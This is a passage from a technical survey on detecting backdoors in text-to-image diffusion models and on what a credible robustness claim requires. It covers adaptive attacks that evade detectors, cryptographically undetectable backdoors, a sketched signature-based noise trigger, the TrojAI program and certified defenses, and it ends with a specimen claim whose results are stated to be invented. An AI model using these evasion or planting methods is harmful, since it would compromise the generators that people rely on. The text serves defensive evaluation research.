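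A trigger that doesn't depend on any one word could be difficult for NaviT2I to detect. Removing almost any word from one of IBA's sentences breaks the pattern and disables the backdoor, so masking any of several words might cause an equally large change, and none would stand out. The 2026 attack whose trigger is the meaning of the prompt could cause the same problem. A defender could compare the average change per word with that of ordinary prompts, but this would work only if the backdoored model's average were clearly higher.

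An attacker could also try to delay the trigger's effect until after the first step. This wouldn't work with an altered text encoder, because the denoising network receives the same embedding at every step. It might work with an altered denoising network, which also receives the step number. The experiment with switched prompts suggests that a long delay would weaken the backdoor. But a delay of one step out of 50 might barely weaken it, especially if the target is a style or a small patch, because neither changes the overall layout.

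## What a credible robustness claim requires

Mo and colleagues describe TERD as effective even against "sophisticated adaptive attacks", although the adaptive attack they ran only made existing triggers fainter. Claims of robustness are often wider than the experiments behind them, partly because nobody writes them out in full. The claim "this defense protects generators against backdoors of class C" can be tested once its developers define the class and say how much failure they allow. For a detector that screens inputs, it could read

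$$\max_{A\in C}\,P(\text{target appears and no alarm}\mid A)\le\beta,\qquad P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{clean input})\le\alpha$$

where $A$ is an attack, $\beta$ is the largest acceptable share of triggered inputs that both produce the target and escape detection, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. A method that removes backdoors raises no alarms, so its developers would replace $\alpha$ with a limit on lost image quality.

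The maximum is the difficult part, because it runs over every attack in the class, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### The premises of the claim

The class C comes from the threat model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) defines an adaptive attacker who knows the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules, cannot see its weights or gradients, and can query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds. A claim about image generators needs the same precision. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that unknowingly downloads a backdoored model, fine-tunes it on private data and deploys it. A claim meant for that company has to specify whether the detector runs before or after the fine-tuning.

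A written threat model is useful even if real attackers ignore it. For example, a detector that looks for triggers in prompts is no use against the attacks in two papers. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes an attack that replaces the function that draws random numbers and leaves the weights and the prompt untouched. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes one that poisons training images so that the model adds a logo without any trigger. If the detector's threat model is written down, operators know to check the software and the training data by other means. Without a written threat model, the developers can dismiss any successful attack afterward as out of scope.

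Tests also have to cover the trigger channels and target types in the claim. An attacker can place a trigger in the starting noise, the prompt, or the input picture of an image-to-image model, where *Parasite* (2025) uses steganography to hide it in the picture's data. Three channels, five types of target and three families of generator make 45 combinations, so testing 20 models for each would require 900 models. Few laboratories have the resources to test that many, but they can still test five combinations properly and make a claim about those five.

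Developers should fix the procedure for setting the threshold before the test, and let each operator calculate the number. For example, the threshold could be set to flag the most suspicious 1% of 5,000 ordinary prompts on the model in question. A fixed number can fail on the next model, since FTT's false alarm rate appeared to rise from about 8% to 49% between two sets of backdoored models.

The attacker in the test must know the defense. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defenses tested only on static benchmarks should not count as robust, though *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* grants that such tests are useful as a baseline. Attack developers already respond to detectors. Truong and Le found that the triggers they had optimized for effectiveness were still detectable, so they also limited how many values a trigger may change and by how much. A better-informed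 attacker is always conceivable, but a robustness claim can limit its scope by stating the attacker's knowledge and budget, as the web-agent benchmark does.

Preserved utility may seem negotiable. Someone who fears that a generator will produce illegal pictures might accept much worse image quality, but needs to know how much worse. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe a metric that combines security and utility. TrojAI was a program of IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, and it scored methods that remove backdoors by their fidelity:

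$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

A method that stops half of the attacks without reducing accuracy has a fidelity of 0.5, and so does a method that stops every attack but halves the accuracy. The single number is convenient for a leaderboard, but a user choosing between these methods needs to know both the share of attacks stopped and the share of accuracy kept.

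The number of independently trained models limits the precision of any result. Edited copies of one model are not independent, because they share nearly all their weights. Researchers are tempted to make hundreds of them anyway, because EvilEdit can plant a backdoor in under a second and training hundreds of generators from scratch would cost far too much. TrojAI's organizers trained models from scratch where they could, because they found that detection became significantly easier when all the models were fine-tuned from one known original. Starting from several base models and reporting the results for each is an affordable compromise.

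Finally, the tests must include current generators. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) reports that one attack remained effective on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 despite their differences, so attackers can reuse a method on newer models. Detectors may not transfer as easily, especially those that need separate cross-attention maps. New generators appear faster than anyone can test them, so a claim will always be somewhat out of date. It should name the versions tested and apply only to those.

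### Why failed attacks prove little

Every attack an evaluator runs gives a lower bound on the maximum in the formula. If the best attack so far gets 4% of its triggered inputs past the detector, $\beta$ is at least 4%, but a better attack might get 80% through. The claim requires an upper bound, and no number of failed attacks can supply one. The usual sample-size rules don't help, because they assume a random sample, and nobody can randomly sample the attacks that people might invent.

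Failed attacks still count as evidence, in proportion to how likely they were to succeed if the detector had a weakness. Suppose a reader thinks at first that an effective attack exists with probability $p$, and that the testing team would find it with probability $q$. If the team fails, the probability that one exists becomes

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

Let $p$ be the probability, before testing, that a defense can be broken, and let $q$ be the chance that an attempt breaks it if it can be broken. With $p=0.9$, a failed half-hearted attempt with $q=0.3$ lowers the probability that the defense can be broken only to 86%. A failed excellent attempt with $q=0.9$ lowers it to 47%. A starting value of 0.9 is not too pessimistic, since Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the adversarial-example defenses they selected.

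Evaluators can't measure $q$, but they can give readers reasons to think it is high. They can first test the attack method on a detector with a known weakness. If a penalty like IBA's fails to hide a backdoor from T2IShield, the attack was probably set up badly, and its failure against a new detector is poor evidence of robustness. Evaluators can also give the attacker more compute until more stops helping, and publish the attack success and detection rates for every penalty strength, so that readers can tell a strong defense from a badly tuned attack. A failed attempt by people who would gain from breaking the detector is stronger evidence than another failed attempt by its developers.

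### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions, which is a further reason for caution. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier, then sells applicants a service that alters a few unimportant digits of their application so that the classifier approves it. The bank wants to find out whether its classifier has such a backdoor.

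A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues prove different results for a user who can only query the classifier (black-box access) and one who can also read its weights (white-box access).

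The black-box construction uses digital signatures, the technique that lets a computer verify that an update comes from the software's real publisher. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. If $f$ is the honest classifier, the company delivers

$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the opposite of }f(x)&\text{if }x\text{ contains a valid signature}\\ f(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

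To find an input on which $\tilde f$ and $f$ differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. That is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure, so testing the classifier on more applications won't reveal a difference. The construction works for any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a version that survives further training by gradient descent, so fine-tuning would not necessarily disable it. But someone who reads the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

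The white-box result removes that weakness for a few simple types of model. Some training algorithms draw random features and then learn how to weight them. The malicious company runs the right algorithm on the right data and tampers only with the random draw. No efficient algorithm can recognize the backdoor, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof for random Fourier features, one such method, assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. A similar result for neural networks with a single hidden layer assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

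*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends these results to a broader class of networks by using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its behavior. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls such constructions far too inefficient to be practical. It presents backdoors with the stronger property that no algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, however long it runs.

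These theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist, which rules out the claim that some efficient detector finds every backdoor in every model. The backdoors in circulation may still be detectable. BadDiffusion, for example, leaves a shift in the network's output that Elijah can find.

### When the defender sees the triggered input

Screening inputs may be easier than screening models, because the defender holds the very input that activates the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game:

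1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ with yes/no outputs and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half of the time, and has to decide which.

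The defender can read the function's full description. The attacker knows the defender's method, so the game assumes an adaptive attack from the start.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class from which both functions come. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. The best guaranteed probability of winning is

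$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The defender achieves this by learning a substitute function from a fairly small random sample of the suspicious function's answers. The sample probably misses the few inputs that the attacker changed, so the substitute should give the original answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most of the substitutes disagree with the suspicious function.

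The proof bounds the error at about $15d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes. For $d=1{,}000$ and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, the bound is 1.5%. A large neural network's VC dimension is usually at least comparable to its number of weights. If it is a billion, the same guarantee requires a backdoor that changes no more than one input in a trillion, and a trigger such as "beautiful cat" is far more common than that. The defender's method also takes exponential time.

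Christiano and colleagues show that a defender with realistic computing time can defend any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Some classes, such as small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, are easier to defend than to learn. For these trees, the defender only checks whether the input ends up at an unusually deep leaf, which takes no longer than running the tree once. But if secure obfuscation and one-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) exist, no efficient defense works for all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker can hide the changed answer in an obfuscated circuit so well that the defender barely does better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

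The positive results require the trigger to be chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, Christiano and colleagues explain, the original and backdoored functions could be symmetrical, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which. Attackers on image generators do choose their triggers, so the guarantee does not cover them. Defense can still work in practice because their methods leave traces that the theory ignores.

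### Do these theorems cover image generators?

Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for classifiers, and Christiano and colleagues prove theirs for functions with yes/no outputs. Christiano and colleagues note that their definition could extend to numerical outputs, or to any outputs with a distance between them, by limiting the average squared difference between $f$ and $f^*$ on ordinary inputs. Distances between pictures can be measured, so a generator with a deterministic sampler would fit the extended definition. But they don't extend their theorems this way, and a text-to-image service that draws new noise for each request returns a random picture even when the prompt is the same.

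Nobody appears to have published a theorem on undetectability or defendability for diffusion image generators. In related theory, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) uses cryptography to construct a learning task in which one input has many valid outputs, and *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) also treats generative tasks. Both papers concern inputs that fool a model at test time, not backdoors planted in it.

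The signature construction looks easy to adapt, at least for black-box access. Suppose an attacker controls the 3,072 values of starting noise for a CIFAR-10 generator. In ordinary noise, each value is equally likely to be positive or negative. The attacker could compute a 512-bit signature of 2,560 values and encode it in the signs of the other 512. If the signature's bits look random, the result looks like ordinary noise, and a network that contained the signature check could respond with the target.

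This is only a sketch. Ordinary training would not teach a network to check signatures, so the attacker would have to build that part by hand, and someone who read the weights might find it. But the earlier limit on faint triggers would not apply, because it assumes the attacker adds the same pattern every time. The searches in Elijah and TERD rely on the same assumption. A signature differs for every noise sample, so there is no fixed pattern to reconstruct.

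### Open attacks, blinded competitions and certificates

Theory neither guarantees nor rules out a useful defense against ordinary attacks on generators, so users need other evidence. The main kinds of evidence differ in who supplies the attacks.

| Evidence | Who supplies the attacks | Are the attacks tuned to the detector? | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open adaptive testing | Anyone who tries to break the detector | Yes | The attempts so far have failed |
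| Blinded competition | The organizers, in advance | Usually not | The detector works on models its developers had never seen |
| Certified guarantee | Nobody, because a proof replaces the test | The proof covers every attack within its limits | No such attack can succeed if the assumptions hold |

For image generators, open adaptive testing has produced the most useful results of 2025 and 2026, most of them negative. IBA showed that T2IShield and UFID fail against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade them. PureDiffusion, Dynamic Attention Analysis and NaviT2I did better, but only in adaptive tests their own developers designed.

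TrojAI is the largest example of blinded testing. From 2020 on, research teams sent their detectors in software containers to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran them on hidden models without an internet connection. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. This total includes the models released to the public for training detectors. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so the organizers kept a further holdout set to check whether teams might have learned about the hidden test set through trial and error. In the submissions they examined from one image round, detectors often did better on the public training models than on hidden ones, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set.

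The program also showed that detectors can transfer poorly. One team's detectors did well on the third round's models but poorly on those of the second and fourth, although all three rounds used image classifiers. Another team's later detectors transferred better. Reese and colleagues found that moving to a different domain, such as from images to language, required significant new work. Removal results also varied. One method reached a fidelity of 0.97 on image classifiers, while the best entry on the language-model leaderboard reproduced in the report had 0.52.

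A blinded test can still be too small to rule out a high error rate. One round on language models had only 12 test models, and even a perfect result on 12 independent models would be compatible with an error rate of 22%. The attacks also aren't adaptive, because the organizers train the models before they see the detectors. Reese and colleagues list adaptive triggers and cryptographically secure backdoors among the problems for future research.

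TrojAI's datasets cover image classification, object detection, language, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, but not image generators. More recent competitions don't cover them either. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a contest to reconstruct triggers in 45 time-series forecasting models. Participants knew the trigger's size and had the clean model from which the organizers had fine-tuned all 45, both of which help a great deal. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) reports on a contest with harsher conditions, in which entrants had to identify backdoored networks using 1% of the clean training data and no knowledge of the attack. Its entry substantially improved on an existing method that reached about 60% accuracy.

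A competition for generators would have to define what counts as finding a trigger. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses unintended triggers, which are inputs that activate a backdoor but differ from the trigger the attacker planted. Scoring by similarity to the planted trigger would give no credit for an unintended one, even though finding it proves that the model is unsafe. Organizers could also make the test adaptive by freezing the detectors, giving them to attacking teams, and then running them on the models those teams submit.

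Certificates come closest to the upper bound that the robustness claim needs. In deep partition aggregation, a method for classifiers, the defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and lets them vote. A poisoned image can affect only one classifier. If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, no set of $p$ poisoned images can change the result as long as

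$$n_1-n_2>2p$$

If the vote is 70 to 20, no set of 24 poisoned images can change the result, whatever they contain. But the defender has to train all the classifiers, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a downloaded model. It would also be hard to extend to generators, because there is no obvious way to take a vote among generated images. Even with such a method, protecting against the 850 poisoned images that BiBadDiff used in BackdoorDM's tests would require a lead of more than 1,700 votes, and therefore at least 1,701 separately trained generators.

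Randomized smoothing makes many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote over the results. Goldwasser and colleagues show that it can neutralize a backdoor without detecting it, but only if the defender knows a limit on how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can plan a larger or differently shaped change. Smoothing can also use a diffusion model to clean up the noisy copies, and *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that a backdoor in that model can greatly weaken the protection.

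Research on certificates remains active, but none appears to exist for backdoors in downloaded image generators. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reported that language models still lacked certified defenses against backdoors and proposed one. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) deals with poisoned training data. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can't guarantee complete removal of backdoors from the models they tested.

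If a service always draws the starting noise itself and accepts no images from users, an attacker can't supply a trigger through either one, and a noise-triggered backdoor can go off only by chance. This guarantee needs no detector, but it depends on trustworthy software, which is what DiffusionHijack attacks.

### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

Some defenders would accept much less than a guarantee. A website that hosts thousands of models can't inspect each by hand, and a detector that catches unmodified copies of BadDiffusion would stop attackers who just run published code. The website could also combine that detector with others. TrojAI's organizers found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of a single team, and they recommend several layers of protection because no single safeguard is sufficient. Module switching makes it harder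 for attackers to prepare because it chooses a new plan at random each time.

How much work a detector adds for attackers depends on whether they can run it themselves. Suppose a public detector catches 90% of backdoored models, and each new attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing. An attacker who tests every model before uploading it needs 10 attempts on average. If each attempt takes two hours, about as long as TooBad takes, that is 20 hours of computing. If the detector catches 99%, it is 200 hours. That would discourage a prankster but not an organization that expects to profit from the attack. Training against the detector can be even faster, since IBA needed about 22 minutes per backdoor to evade T2IShield.

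The opposing view is that a user should trust a model only with a proof or a reliable record of its training. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who has the secret used to build their obfuscated circuit could easily detect the trigger, so information about how a model was made can help where inspection fails. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that, for some kinds of task, cleaning a suspicious model through its inputs and outputs alone is no easier than learning the task again from trusted data.

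Someone who wants the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 can detect any tampering by comparing the file's cryptographic checksum with one from a trusted source. This doesn't work for community versions whose weights are supposed to differ. For those, the trainer could in principle prove that the training followed an agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, that it takes considerably more work than the training itself, and that it is better suited to a supplier who only provides computing power than to one who also designs the training.

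A correct training record is not enough either, because honest training on poisoned images can plant a backdoor. The record must also include where the data came from, and nobody can check millions of web images by eye. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that no earlier method for detecting data poisoning had both a guaranteed detection rate and a known polynomial running time.

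How much evidence a detector needs behind it depends on what the user does when it finds nothing. A site that hosts models can reasonably use an imperfect detector to decide which uploads to examine first, because every real backdoor it finds is a gain. A company that generates training data for cars needs much stronger evidence before it relies on a negative result to approve a model. For that purpose, the evidence so far favors using models from a known source and controlled software, with detectors as an additional check.

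### A specimen claim

The following claim is for an invented detector called PromptSieve. All its test results are made up, but the confidence limits follow from them.

> PromptSieve 1.0 screens English prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, looking for triggers of one to three words whose target is a fixed image, a replaced object or an added style. The attacker may change any weights before the user downloads the model, and can use 100 GPU-hours on each model. The attacker has the detector's code and knows how operators set the threshold, but not which prompts they use. To set the threshold, the operator runs 5,000 ordinary prompts from the service's own users through the model and flags the most suspicious 1%. With this procedure, fixed before the test, PromptSieve flagged 1.1% of new prompts on 30 clean models, and 2.4% on the worst of them. Each backdoored test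 model had its own trigger, which worked at least 80% of the time without the detector. The detector succeeded on a model if fewer than 5% of 200 triggered prompts both produced the target and escaped detection. It succeeded on all 60 models with published attacks, so the true failure rate could be as high as 4.9%. An outside team, whose method had first evaded T2IShield, spent six weeks designing attacks for this detector, which succeeded against them on 51 of 60 models, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 92%. These limits treat the 60 models as independent, but they share three base models, so the real uncertainty is larger. PromptSieve does not change the pictures and adds 0.4 seconds per prompt. It caught 96% of triggered prompts from published attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 carries such a trigger, operators should expect about 115 false alarms for each real catch, so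 they should send flagged prompts to a second check instead of refusing them. The claim does not cover triggers in the starting noise or in input pictures, triggers that consist of a sentence structure or a meaning, small patches, shifts in bias, poisoning without a trigger, backdoors built with cryptography, altered generation software, or other generators and languages. The absence of alarms does not show that a model is clean. The developers will withdraw the claim if anyone shows that an attack within this scope and compute limit defeats the detector on more than a quarter of a new set of at least 60 models.
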